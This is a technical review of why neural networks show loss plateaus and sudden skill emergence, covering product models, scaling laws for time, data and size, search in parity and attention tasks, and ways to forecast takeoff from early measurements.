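The scaling in the scalar formulas also holds for networks with smooth nonlinear units. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the length of the first plateau for networks of any depth with smooth units such as tanh. When the first *r* layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size, the plateau's length doesn't grow as ε shrinks if *r* is 1, grows as ln(1/ε) if *r* is 2, and grows as ε^(−(*r*−2)) if *r* is 3 or more.

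These are the formulas for equal factors, with the number of small layers in place of the number of layers. In a chain of four factors where the small ones start at 0.01 and the others at 1, the plateau lasts about 5,000 units if all four are small, about 100 if three are, and about 5 if two are. With one small factor there is hardly any plateau, as in the last row of the table on unequal factors.

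The other quantity in the formula is Γ, the length of the vector found by multiplying each input by its correct answer and averaging the results. It measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the answer. The plateau is inversely proportional to Γ, just as the scalar plateau is inversely proportional to η*pS*. The theory leaves one constant undetermined, so Rawal and DeWeese fitted it at the smallest ε for each *r* from 1 to 6, then predicted the plateaus at the other scales with close agreement. They repeated the test on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and a constant fitted at one MNIST setting also predicted the plateaus on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that plateau length depends on initialization in nonlinear networks, at least when the experimenter deliberately makes some layers small at the start.

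The theory applies only when Γ is above zero, which rules out sparse parity. For targets that require a search, *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that the learning time grows as a power of the number of inputs. The theory is also limited in explaining stages, because when the target combined several features and the network had a single output, the features left the first saddle together, as one fixed blend. The product model therefore assumes separate skills with separate takeoffs, and a deep network with small weights doesn't automatically behave that way. Rawal and DeWeese also point to Alternating Gradient Flows, a 2025 framework for two-layer networks by Kunin and colleagues, which predicts the order and timing of later stages by splitting training into slow alignment and rapid growth.

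### Ordinary training

The formulas assume gradient flow from small weights, and practical training differs in several ways. Finite steps matter least, since they barely delayed the curve in the 345-step example. Gissin and colleagues proved that their exponential condition for two factors still holds with finite steps if the learning rate is not too large.

A larger learning rate shortens the plateau, but above η*pS* = 1, two-factor training can't settle at its target. Just below that limit, each factor roughly doubles with each step, so strength quadruples, and a skill that starts at 0.001 is half learned after about five steps. All skills share one learning rate, so the most frequent skill sets the limit for the rest. A skill that is a thousand times rarer then needs about 3,450 steps to get that far, and no learning rate within the limit can reduce that number by much.

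Practical training also estimates each slope from a small random batch of examples. This noise can help training leave a saddle, but the general results that Rawal and DeWeese review depend on downward curvature, which the saddle at zero lacks when there are three or more small factors. In the product model, the noise is also weak near that saddle, because each example's slope is multiplied by the other factors and shrinks with them. Rawal and DeWeese report that their predictions held under both finite steps and random batches.

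Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, could matter much more. It divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's recent slopes, so updates are no longer small when the slopes are small, which is what causes the plateau. Without noise, a learning rate of 0.001 raises every factor by about 0.001 per step. A skill whose factors start at 0.01 then reaches half strength after about 700 steps if it has two factors and 830 if it has four. The skill's frequency also cancels, so common and rare skills would emerge together. These figures are calculated from the toy model, not measured. In a large network, each parameter also receives noisy slopes from many other skills, so the cancellation should be far from complete. Still, language models trained with Adam do show plateaus, and small starting factors are probably not the whole cause.

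Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, should also shorten plateaus. A layer with tiny weights then passes its input on almost unchanged, so it no longer counts as a small factor. The layer's own contribution is usually still a product of at least two weight matrices, so the plateau's length would follow a logarithm instead of a power law. This is again an inference from the scalar chain. Residual connections don't remove plateaus entirely. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier studies that found stepwise loss curves in residual networks and vision transformers when varying the scale of the starting weights or of feature learning.

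Standard initialisation is the hardest case to judge. It usually sizes the random weights so that signal strength stays roughly the same from layer to layer, which leaves no layer small in Rawal and DeWeese's sense. Nam and colleagues, however, describe practical networks as often starting from small weights. Both descriptions can be true, because the individual weights in a wide layer are small even when their combined effect is not. The formula for a skill depends on *R*₀ rather than directly on either of these quantities, and a network with large random weights can still have almost no initial strength in a particular skill.

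In practice, researchers have to measure part of the plateau's length. Nam and colleagues fitted a constant to their single-skill network, and it makes the times predicted by the two-factor formula 22 times longer. Such a constant changes the predicted time for every skill by the same proportion, so the formula can still predict how much later one skill emerges than another.

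## How many parameters each skill needs, and which resource is the limit

A model with unlimited training time and data can still lack a skill because it has no parameters left to represent it. The basic product model has *N* skill functions, one for each of the *N* most frequent skills, and each function has its own pair of trainable parameters. After enough training, the model has fully learned those *N* skills and none of the rarer ones.

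A neural network can't compute a parity with a single hidden unit, so Nam and colleagues split each skill function into *N*c pieces. *N* now counts the pieces in the whole model, and it corresponds to the number of hidden units in a two-layer network. The first *N*c pieces go to the most frequent skill, the next *N*c to the second, and so on until the pieces run out. Call the skill that receives the last piece *q*, and let *r* be the number of pieces it has. With unlimited time and data, the strength of the *k*-th skill ends at:

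*R*ₖ = *S* if *k* is less than *q*

*R*ₖ = *Sr*/*N*c if *k* equals *q*

*R*ₖ = 0 if *k* is greater than *q*

For example, if the model has ten pieces and each skill needs four, it learns the first two skills fully, reaches half strength on the third and learns nothing of the fourth.

The middle line holds because the pieces are uncorrelated, each has an average square of 1, and their sum divided by √*N*c is the skill function *g*. Training gives every available piece the coefficient *S*/√*N*c, and each piece has a correlation of 1/√*N*c with *g*, so each one adds *S*/*N*c to the strength. Each piece also lowers the loss on the skill by the same amount, so the loss falls to ½*S*²(1 − *r*/*N*c). A skill with half its pieces therefore still has half its initial loss, whereas a skill at half strength in the basic model has only a quarter. The difference comes from errors in the available pieces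 that the missing ones would have cancelled.

Frequency matters here only because it determines the order of the skills. The *k*-th skill is complete at *kN*c pieces, however rare it is. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^(−1.6), so the fifth skill needs about 13 times as much training time or data as the first, but only five times as many hidden units.

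The model assumes that the network completes the most common skills first. This is sensible because an extra piece for a skill of frequency *p* lowers the total loss by *pS*²/(2*N*c), so this order makes the best use of a limited supply of pieces. But gradient descent doesn't always find the best use of a small network.

### Networks with too few units

To test the formula, Nam and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on five skills, each the parity of three bits in a 32-bit string. Every run lasted 500,000 steps with 4,000 fresh examples per step, a total of two billion, so neither time nor data should have been the limit. They fitted *N*c to networks trained on a single skill, found *N*c = 4, and used that value to predict the curves for five skills.

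Four units per skill is a plausible requirement, since the small network with tied weights described earlier represents the parity of three bits exactly with three units. Each unit has 37 incoming weights (32 for the string and five for the bits that specify which skill to use) and one outgoing weight, so a skill takes about 150 parameters, far more than the two in the basic model.

The prediction roughly matched the average over 50 runs, but the runs varied much more than those in the team's companion experiments, which limited training time or data instead of width. The paper lists ten of the runs at a width of ten units. For that width, the formula predicts full strength for two skills and half strength for the third. The table shows strength as a share of *S*.

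| Skill | Predicted | Eight typical runs | Run that skipped skill 3 | Run that skipped skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 to 0.92 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(One value for skill 2 among the typical runs is printed as 4.5, presumably a misprint.)

The typical runs follow the predicted order, although all eight do better on the third skill than the formula predicts, averaging 0.71. The exceptions learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one. Skipping the third skill for the fourth is a fairly small mistake, because their frequencies differ by only about four percentage points. Skipping the second is a larger mistake and harder to explain as a change of order. By the formula, that run had two units left after learning the first and third skills, yet it reached only 0.04 on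 the second.

One such failure in ten runs lowers the mean strength of the second skill from about 0.95 to 0.86 and gives a standard deviation close to 0.3, though no run ended near 0.86. The averaged curve can therefore slope gently even when each run either learned the skill or missed it.

The choice of optimiser makes this result harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent in their other two-layer experiments, but they used Adam here because networks with too few units tend to get stuck near almost flat saddle points. They expected both optimisers to reach the same solution when data are unlimited, and they suspect that the exceptional runs started from weights that happened to favour a rarer skill. But Adam may have caused some of the exceptions, since it removed the advantage of frequent skills altogether in the earlier noise-free calculation. Repeating the experiment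 with plain gradient descent would help to show whether it did, if enough runs escaped the saddles.

### Three limits in one formula

The basic product model puts training time, data and size into a single expression for the loss. Suppose a model with *N* skill functions trains for *T* steps on a fixed set of *D* examples, of which *d*ₖ call on the *k*-th skill. Its average loss on new examples is

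*L* = (*S*²/2) Σₖ≤ɴ *p*ₖ/(1 + (*S*/*R*₀ − 1)⁻¹e^(2η(*d*ₖ/*D*)*ST*))² + (*S*²/2) Σₖ>ɴ *p*ₖ

The first sum covers the skills for which the model has a function, and the second covers the rest. A skill's learning speed depends on *d*ₖ/*D*, its share of the training set, while its weight in the loss is its true frequency *p*ₖ. If a skill never appears in the training set, *d*ₖ is zero, so the exponential stays at 1 and training does not reduce the loss on that skill.

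In this example, the list of skills is infinite, with frequencies proportional to *k*⁻², and *S* = 1, *R*₀ = 0.001 and η = 0.1 as before. The model has *N* = 6 functions and trains for *T* = 1,000 steps on *D* = 100 examples. The table gives the counts.

| Skill | Frequency | Examples | Strength after 1,000 steps | Held back by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 15% | 15 | 100% | – |
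| 3 | 6.8% | 7 | 99.9% | – |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4 | 75% | time |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2 | 5% | time |
| 6 | 1.7% | 0 | 0.1% | data |
| 7 | 1.2% | 1 | 0% | size |

Training time is the limit for the next skill. Another 1,000 steps would complete the fourth skill and bring the fifth to 75 per cent, and by step 3,000 the fifth would be at 99 per cent. Further training would then achieve almost nothing, because the training data contain no examples of the sixth skill and the model has no function for the seventh.

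The largest part of the loss is a poor guide to which resource to add next. At step 1,000 the loss is 13.4 per cent of *S*²/2, which is roughly the loss before training. The fourth and fifth skills together account for 2.4 percentage points of this, the sixth for 1.7, and the skills from the seventh onward, for which the model has no functions, for 9.3. Adding a seventh function would hardly change the loss, because a skill that appears in one example in a hundred reaches only 0.7 per cent of its target strength in 1,000 steps. Doubling the training time would lower the loss to 11.2 per cent.

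With a long list of skills, the same reasoning gives a power law for each resource. If the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)) and the model has learned every skill up to rank *K*, the remaining loss is proportional to *K*^(−α). The number of functions needed to reach rank *K* is proportional to *K*, while the time or data needed is proportional to *K*^(α+1). The loss falls as *N*^(−α) when size is the limit, as *T*^(−α/(α+1)) when time is, and as *D*^(−α/(α+1)) when data are. Nam and colleagues define compute as *C* = *T* × *N* and find that the best split allows just enough time to learn the *N*-th skill, which makes the loss fall as *C*^(−α/(α+2)). For α = 1, doubling the size halves the loss, doubling time or data lowers it by 29 per cent, and doubling compute lowers it by 21 per cent.

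The limit is roughly whichever of *T*, *D* and *N*^(α+1) is smallest, once *T* is scaled by the learning rate and the target. The proofs require much wider margins between them. For example, guaranteeing that time is the limit takes far more than *T*³ examples, or over a billion for a thousand steps, which is probably much stricter than necessary. A small α is a more practical problem. With α = 0.1, even 50,000 skill functions leave a substantial part of the loss in the skills beyond them, and the model's loss curve visibly departs from a straight power law.

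The evidence for these laws in networks is less direct than it may appear from the graphs. Nam and colleagues compare the power laws with the product model's own loss formula, which checks the algebra. For networks, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks* (Nam, 2024) relies on the power laws that Michaud and colleagues measured. Each experiment on individual skills limits one resource and makes the other two effectively unlimited, so these experiments don't test the combined formula when all three run short, as in the example.

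### What the product contributes

Multiplication is needed to produce a plateau, but it doesn't change the exponents of any of the power laws, including those for data and size. Nam and colleagues show this in an appendix by replacing each product with a single parameter and keeping the same skill functions, so that each skill follows the apple-price curve. The exponent for time stays the same because *p*ₖ and *T* appear only as a product. A skill that is half as frequent therefore follows the same curve at half the speed, and the shape of the curve changes the total loss only by a constant factor. For α = 1 and *R*₀ a thousandth of *S*, the product model's loss late in training is about 2.7 times that of the one-parameter model.

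Only the sigmoid growth of a skill's strength over time requires the product. When data or model size is limited, the final strengths are the same with or without it. With unlimited time, either model learns a skill if it has the function and at least one example. The versions with several pieces per skill also agree, because from small starting values both end at the solution that fits the training examples with the smallest coefficients.

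Nam and colleagues present three successful comparisons with networks, for time, data and size. The data and size comparisons would have come out the same without any multiplication, so they instead test the assumptions that each skill has its own function, that learning one doesn't interfere with learning another, and, for size, that the model completes skills in order of frequency. These assumptions are substantial, and the agreement gives them some support on this task. But the task consists of separate skills, and every input has a marker for the skill it requires, so interference has little chance to appear.

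Multiplication may still matter indirectly. In a real network, the skills share the same hidden units. Nam and colleagues speculate that the parameters useful for a frequent skill grow so much faster than the rest that the network finishes learning one skill before it starts on the next, which would keep the skills from interfering. If so, frequent skills would also take up the hidden units first, and training would produce the order that the size formula assumes. With one parameter per skill, all skills would start growing at once, and this explanation would not apply. The narrow networks don't test the idea well, though, because Adam tends to reduce the differences in speed that it depends on.

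### Counting the fitted constants

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the model captures emergence with time, data and size "using a single fit parameter". This is correct for each resource separately, but the three together require three constants: *B*² = 1/22 for time (the factor that makes learning 22 times slower), *D*c = 800 examples per skill for data, and *N*c = 4 units per skill for size. Nam describes this more exactly in his thesis, as a separate extended model with its own adjustable constant for each kind of emergence.

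Three constants are still few for fifteen curves, five for each resource, especially since none was fitted to the five-skill networks. The more serious problem is that the constants belong to different models. The time constant slows the learning of an undivided skill function. The data extension divides the same function into 800 pieces, because the model needs about as many examples as pieces to learn a skill. The size extension divides it into four. A model with four pieces per skill would need only about four examples of each skill, and a model with 800 would need 4,000 hidden units for five skills, although the networks in the time and data experiments had 1,000. Each extension describes a shortage of one resource, and putting all three constants into the combined formula would not give a consistent model.

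The constants also depend on the network and the task. Nam and colleagues used *B*² = 1/3 instead of 1/22 for the three-unit network with tied weights. Longer strings or parities of more bits would presumably also require new values, and finding them would require training another single-skill network.

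## Networks that must first discover the skill

The constants that Nam and colleagues fitted to single-skill networks, or calibration constants, compensate for a search process that the product model leaves out. A neural network has to "discover" the function for each skill, as Nam and colleagues put it, so its plateau can have two causes. One is that the weights start small and have to grow, which the product model describes. The other is the search, in which the weights turn towards the inputs that matter. Until they have turned most of the way, the output hardly correlates with the answer, however large the weights are.

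### What one constant can absorb

Every skill in the experiments is a parity of three bits in a 32-bit string, so the network should need about the same number of examples of each skill to discover it. A skill that appears half as often then takes twice as long to discover and twice as long to grow, so a single slowdown factor, such as the factor of 22 for training time, accounts for both delays.

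The sigmoid formula does not include the length of the string or the number of relevant bits, so the product model predicts no change in the delay when either one changes. A 32-bit string has 4,960 possible sets of three positions, and a 64-bit string has 41,664. If the delay rose in proportion to the number of sets, the factor would have to rise from 22 to about 185 for the 64-bit string, or to about 160 for four relevant bits in a 32-bit string. These figures are only illustrations, because the number of sets is a rough guide to difficulty and real networks may scale differently. Finding a new constant for each task size would require training another network.

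### A model with both delays

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) obtained explicit takeoff times even for a network that has to search. The input is *d* random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The target is a sum of many components, each of which depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. The directions are at right angles to one another, and the *j*-th component has strength *a*ⱼ. All components use the same function of position, which has no linear or quadratic part (its information exponent, the lowest degree in its expansion in Hermite polynomials, is above 2). As with parity, simple correlations between the inputs and the answer therefore do not reveal the directions.

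The network has two layers and uses the same function in its hidden units. Each unit has a vector of weights whose direction determines what the unit responds to. The squared length of the vector, *R*, determines how much the unit contributes to the output, so *R* is a product of two equal factors. Suppose the target has one component of strength *a*, and the shared function is the fourth Hermite polynomial. Let *u* be the squared cosine of the angle between the unit's direction and the hidden one. Gradient flow on the loss then gives:

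d*u*/d*t* = 8*au*²(1 − *u*)

d*R*/d*t* = 4*R*(*au*² − *R*)

The first equation describes the search, and it doesn't contain *R*, so a tiny unit turns as fast as a large one. The second describes growth. *R* barely changes while *u* is small, but follows the equation behind the two-factor sigmoid once *u* is close to 1. A random direction in *d* dimensions has a squared cosine of about 1/*d*, and the table starts from that value, with *a* = 1.

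| Inputs, *d* | Starting *R* | Time until *u* = ½ | Time until *R* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 126 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹² | 126 | 133 |
| 2,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 251 | 254 |

Making the starting strength a million times smaller adds about 3.5 units of time, while doubling the number of inputs adds 125. If the direction were known in advance, a network unit starting at 10⁻⁶ would reach half strength after 3.5 units of time. A calibrated sigmoid would therefore need its time scale multiplied by 37 to match the first row and by 74 to match the third. Within a row, the same factor would work for components of every strength, because halving a component's strength roughly doubles the time it takes in both phases.

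Stretching the sigmoid does not reproduce the shape of this network's learning curve. While *u* is small, the first equation has the solution *u* = 1/(1/*u*₀ − 8*at*), where *u*₀ is the starting value. The first doubling of *u* takes half of the whole search, the second takes a quarter, and so on. This growth accelerates more sharply than that of a product of *L* equal factors, whose growth equation has an exponent of 2 − 2/*L*, which is below the exponent of 2 here however large *L* is. In the first row, the network's strength rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about one unit of time, whereas the sigmoid stretched by a factor of 37 would take about 41. The parity networks that Nam and colleagues trained differed from the calibrated sigmoid in the opposite direction, levelling off more slowly. Their search must have accelerated less sharply than this one, or accounted for less of the delay.

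A higher information exponent makes the search longer. If the exponent is *k*, takeoff time grows as *d*^(*k*/2−1), so doubling the number of inputs doubles the time for *k* = 4 and quadruples it for *k* = 6. The number of training steps grows faster still, because noise from individual examples requires a smaller learning rate as *d* rises. For *k* = 4, the proof uses on the order of *d*³ steps, times a power of the number of components.

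Ren and colleagues proved that many components can be learned separately, even though a unit could be drawn towards several directions at once and the units affect one another through the shared error. If the strengths follow a power law, *a*ⱼ proportional to *j*^(−β), the *j*-th component takes off at a time proportional to *j*^β *d*^(*k*/2−1). It goes from almost entirely unlearned shortly before that time to almost completely learned shortly afterwards. The theorem covers training both layers together, with one fresh example per step.

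The proof works because small units hardly affect one another and because a component disappears from the error once a unit has learned it, so no other unit is drawn towards it. For β above ½, the separate drops add up to a loss that falls as *t*^((1−2β)/β) until the network runs out of units. Ren and colleagues simulated a network with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 components and β = 0.8, and measured how the best loss for each amount of compute falls as compute increases. The slope was slightly steeper than the predicted power of −⅓, which they attribute to the finite number of components.

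This bears on the 2025 position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, in which Nam, Lee and colleagues justify supplying the functions in advance on the grounds that frequent skills finish first. Ren and colleagues prove this kind of separation in finishing times for a network that receives no functions in advance. But their proof requires very small starting weights, far more inputs than components, and hidden directions at right angles to each other. It also relies on the long search to keep the components apart.

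### Finding the right token

A language model also has to find which earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) matter for the next one, and Baherwani and colleagues traced jumps in the Pythia models to attention patterns. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where only the last of *M* tokens matters. Each token is a list of *d* random numbers, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. The paper's simplified model takes an attention-weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by a weight matrix. The matrix starts at zero, and every token starts with the same share of attention, 1/*M*.

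Zucchet and colleagues reduce the training of this model to two variables. One is *w*, the size of the weight matrix in the direction of the correct one. The other is Δ, the lead of the last token's attention score over the rest. If α is the last token's share of attention, and we ignore the noise from the other tokens, the equations are:

d*w*/d*t* = α(√*d* − α*w*)/*d*

dΔ/d*t* = α(1 − α)*w*(√*d* − α*w*)/*d*

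Training has to bring the product α*w* up to √*d*. While *w* is zero, Δ can't move, so the matrix must learn something from the blurred average before attention can start to shift. After that, the matrix's learning and the shift in attention speed each other up. Near the start, both grow at a rate of 1/(*M*√*d*), so the plateau's length is proportional to *M*√*d*, up to a logarithmic factor.

The search over positions acts as a small starting factor, as in the product model, but its size depends on the sequence length. This works because the right token already contributes a little to the average. Parity provides no such partial signal, so the search is much harder.

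The end of the curve also differs from a sigmoid. Once attention is close to 1, the softmax (the function that turns scores into shares) makes the loss almost flat in Δ. In the reduced equations, with the noise included, the remaining loss then falls roughly as 1/*t* instead of exponentially, although little loss is left by then.

Repeating tokens, either within a sequence or across training sequences, shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears *b* times in a sequence, its total share of attention starts at *b*/*M*, and the plateau is *b* times shorter. If a fraction *q* of the training sequences have the same special token in the relevant position, the length of the plateau is divided by about √(*q*²*d* + (1 − *q*)²), which is about 4 for *d* = 64 and *q* = ½. The model learns to handle this repeated token first, which moves attention to the right position and so helps it learn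 all the other tokens. The plateau is shorter even on test sequences without the repeated token.

In the basic product model, making one skill more frequent slows the others down by taking training examples away from them. Here it speeds them up at first, because they all need the same attention pattern, but learning the other tokens eventually takes longer than it would have without repetition.

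Zucchet and colleagues also measured plateaus in ordinary two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some learned a version of the same task in which the relevant positions varied and a marker identified them. Others learned associative recall, in which the transformer receives a list of pairs, followed by the first half of one pair, and must supply the second half. The table gives the powers that fitted the plateau lengths.

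| Setting | Power of sequence length | Power of dimension | Power of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, theory | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Simplified model, simulation | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.99 |
| Transformer, marked token | 0.80 | 1.29 | −0.80 |
| Transformer, associative recall | 2.25 (pairs) | 0.79 (vocabulary) | – |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. Doubling the number of pairs makes the recall plateau almost five times as long, whereas the simplified model would predict a doubling. Recall needs two attention patterns, which the transformers learned at the same time, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the patterns' delays multiply. The optimiser also changed the exponents, so even the scaling must be refitted for each setting. Repetition within a sequence sped up the emergence of recall by up to a factor of four, and repetition across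 sequences by up to a factor of two. Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts that failed on new data, such as choosing the most frequent value in the list.

### What transformers do during the plateau

If search causes a plateau, supplying the result of the search should remove it. Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this on a small transformer in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. The model received 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. With normal training, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

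They then took the attention weights and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each number) from a finished run, froze them, and retrained the other layers from random weights. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead froze the finished feedforward layer, which processes each position separately after attention, and also when they froze the finished embeddings and output layer. The delay therefore came mainly from finding the attention pattern. Growing the other layers from their usual starting weights caused no comparable delay on its own.

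A gentler intervention gave the same result. Multiplying attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the transformer learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn much later. Gopalani and Hu ran these tests without softmax in the attention, to exclude one known cause of slow learning, but found similar behaviour with softmax. They do not explain why attention is slow to learn. One plausible reason is that the correct positions start with only a small share of the attention, as in Zucchet and colleagues' model.

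During the plateau, the transformer also quickly learned to copy the first number, which is the easiest part of the task, but it tended to repeat itself for the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal vectors for different positions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Repeating one number is easy to learn, and a task that required only this showed no plateau in the loss. A real network can therefore spend a plateau producing a poor but easily learned answer, whereas a skill on its plateau in the basic product model contributes almost nothing to the output.

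Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour early in the training of language models. In four Pythia models, the average cosine between internal vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results show that large models pass through a similar repetitive state, but they don't link that state to the later emergence of any particular skill.

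### Width as extra chances of success

In the size formula of Nam and colleagues, the number of hidden units limits how many skills a network can hold, and units beyond those needed to hold the skills have no effect. When a network must first discover a skill, extra units can also make the skill easier to find, because a wide network starts with many random units and some will be closer than others to what the task requires.

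Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this with sparse parity and a fixed set of training examples. They start from a bound on the number of parameters times the number of training steps times the number of examples behind each gradient estimate, divided by the chance of success. If the result is below roughly half the number of possible sets of relevant positions, there is at least one parity that gradient descent has less than that chance of learning. With six relevant bits out of 100, there are about 1.2 billion such sets. The bound allows a shortage of one resource to be offset by more of another, or by accepting a lower chance of success. It is only a minimum requirement, and its proof assumes worst-case noise in the gradients.

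Edelman and colleagues then proved that networks can make some of these trades. They initially connected each hidden unit to *s* randomly chosen input bits and set its other weights to zero, though training could later change every weight. A unit is lucky if its *s* bits include all the relevant ones. Suppose four of 100 bits are relevant. About one unit in 16 is lucky with *s* = 50, and about one in 625 with *s* = 20. A lucky unit with *s* = 20 only has to distinguish the relevant bits from 16 others, so it needs about one-sixteenth as many examples, but the network must be about 39 times as wide to have as many lucky units.

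The chance that a network contains at least one lucky unit rises quickly with width. If one unit in 625 is lucky, the chance is 15 per cent for a network with 100 units, 80 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 3,000. Once a network contains lucky units, they can perform the skill, and training the output layer gives them most of the weight.

Edelman and colleagues found support for this picture in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. The usual random starting weights gave the same pattern as sparse ones, although the proofs cover only sparse ones. In some narrower networks, however, adding examples made success less likely or slower. Wider networks also generally did better on 16 real tabular datasets, but Edelman and colleagues call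 those comparisons preliminary.

How much time width saves depends on the kind of search. In Ren and colleagues' model, when the information exponent is 4, the time needed to find a component is inversely proportional to the best starting value of *u*. The best of ten random units typically starts at about three times the average value, and the best of 1,000 at about eleven times. Increasing the width from ten units to 1,000 therefore shortens the search to a little under a third. By the same theorem, learning the strongest *K* components takes on the order of *K* ln *K* units, so width also limits the number of skills. The factor *K* provides one unit for each component, and the logarithm adds enough spare units for each component to get a good start.

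A network's random starting weights can also change the order in which it learns skills. Ren and colleagues match units to components by combining the strength of each component with the starting direction of each unit, so a weaker component can be learned first if some unit starts close enough to it. In Nam and colleagues' parity experiments, the third skill is about 1.6 times as common as the fourth. If the same rule held there, a unit with 1.6 times the starting advantage on the fourth skill would cancel that difference. That would be consistent with the result in which a narrow network learned the fourth skill and skipped the third, though nobody has measured the starting advantages of its units.

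Width probably also affects the calibration constant for time. The network used to fit it had 1,000 hidden units, far more than it needed. If the extra units helped it find the skill sooner, a 100-unit network would need a slowdown factor larger than 22, even though it has enough units for all five skills. Training single-skill networks of several widths on the same strings, with the same optimiser, would test this.

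## Signs of learning before a skill appears

In the two-factor model, a skill's strength grows at a constant rate throughout its plateau, even though its performance graph looks flat from one checkpoint to the next. If researchers can measure the strength precisely enough to detect this growth, they can predict when the skill will take off.

### Extrapolating from the plateau

While *R* is small, its logarithm rises in an almost straight line. The logarithm of *R*/(*S* − *R*) is more convenient because it rises in a straight line throughout and crosses zero at half strength. Suppose *R*/*S* is 0.001 at step 1,000 and 0.002 at step 1,200. The second logarithm then goes from −6.91 to −6.21, a rise of 0.69 in 200 steps. At that pace, the skill should take off near step 2,140 and reach half strength near step 2,990, when the logarithm reaches zero. At step 1,200 the skill's loss has fallen by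 only 0.4 per cent, too little to notice on an ordinary loss curve.

With three or more factors, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the same forecast is too late. In the table, each skill has equal factors, and all the skills have matching readings at step 1,000 and again at step 1,200.

| Factors | *R*/*S* at step 1,400 | Forecast for half strength | Actual half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
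| 2 | 0.0040 | step 2,990 | step 2,990 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | step 2,990 | step 1,885 |
| 4 | 0.0058 | step 2,990 | step 1,670 |

A third reading reveals the faster growth, and someone who knows the number of factors can account for it. During the plateau, *R*^(−1/3) falls in a nearly straight line with three factors, and *R*^(−1/2) does with four.

Unequal factors cause the opposite error. In the earlier example with factors of 0.10 and 0.010, strength doubles within the first ten steps. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach half strength at step 95. It actually does so at step 289, because *R* at first climbs at a nearly constant speed, so the later doublings take much longer.

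When training has to search for the skill function, the time between the first signs of learning and the skill's appearance can be very short. For example, if the squared cosine in Ren and colleagues' model doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 between steps 1,000 and 1,200, it would reach 0.5 at about step 1,400.

Measurement error is another problem, because researchers have to estimate *R* from a sample of test examples. In the basic model every example gives exactly *R*, but a trained network's output also contains parts unrelated to the skill. If those parts are typically a tenth the size of *S*, measuring a strength of 0.001 to within 10 per cent takes about a million examples. Even with that precision, a first reading 10 per cent too high and a second 10 per cent too low would move the forecast from step 2,990 to about 3,760. The reverse errors would move it to about 2,570. Waiting until step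 1,600 for the second reading narrows this range to between 2,840 and 3,170 but delays the forecast.

Not knowing *S* matters much less. If the true target is twice the assumed one, the skill must double once more, so it reaches half strength only about 200 steps later.

The hardest requirement is knowing which function to correlate the model's output with. Nam and colleagues define skill strength using the skill function, and for parity even a nearly correct guess at that function is useless. With three hidden positions in a 32-bit string, researchers could track all 4,960 candidate parities until one stood out from the noise, at a strength of roughly four standard errors. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a skill in a language model.

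With one constant fitted to a single-skill network, Nam and colleagues' formula predicted roughly when each of five parity skills would appear. But a good match on an ordinary scale is little evidence that the formula is accurate for strengths below 1 per cent, where the forecast has to work. Skills may also grow faster than the formula assumes. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network whose output is a product of *k* linear functions, each of which has to pick out one hidden bit. When there are two hidden bits, the relevant weights grow exponentially. When there are three or more, they grow faster than that, as in the product model with the same number of factors. If the string is long, the network's accuracy stays near 50 per cent for almost the whole run, because the relevant weights first have to outgrow the combined effect of the irrelevant ones.

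### Measures that need the solution

Barak and colleagues call a quantity a progress measure if it helps predict how much longer a network must train before it succeeds. This definition is broad enough to include the step counter of a program that tries every set of positions in a fixed order. More informative measures are based on the solution and track how far the network has moved towards it.

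One such measure for parity is the Fourier gap. A network's gradient contains a slope for each input weight, and when it is averaged over all possible strings, the slopes for the hidden positions can be larger than those for the others. The gap is this difference. Barak and colleagues proved that it exists at the start of training for a ReLU unit with equal weights and an even number *k* of hidden positions among *n*. It shrinks as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Detecting it in the first gradient takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, or about 125,000 for four hidden positions among 50. The correct positions therefore have a small advantage from the first step, even though the network's answers are still no better than guesses.

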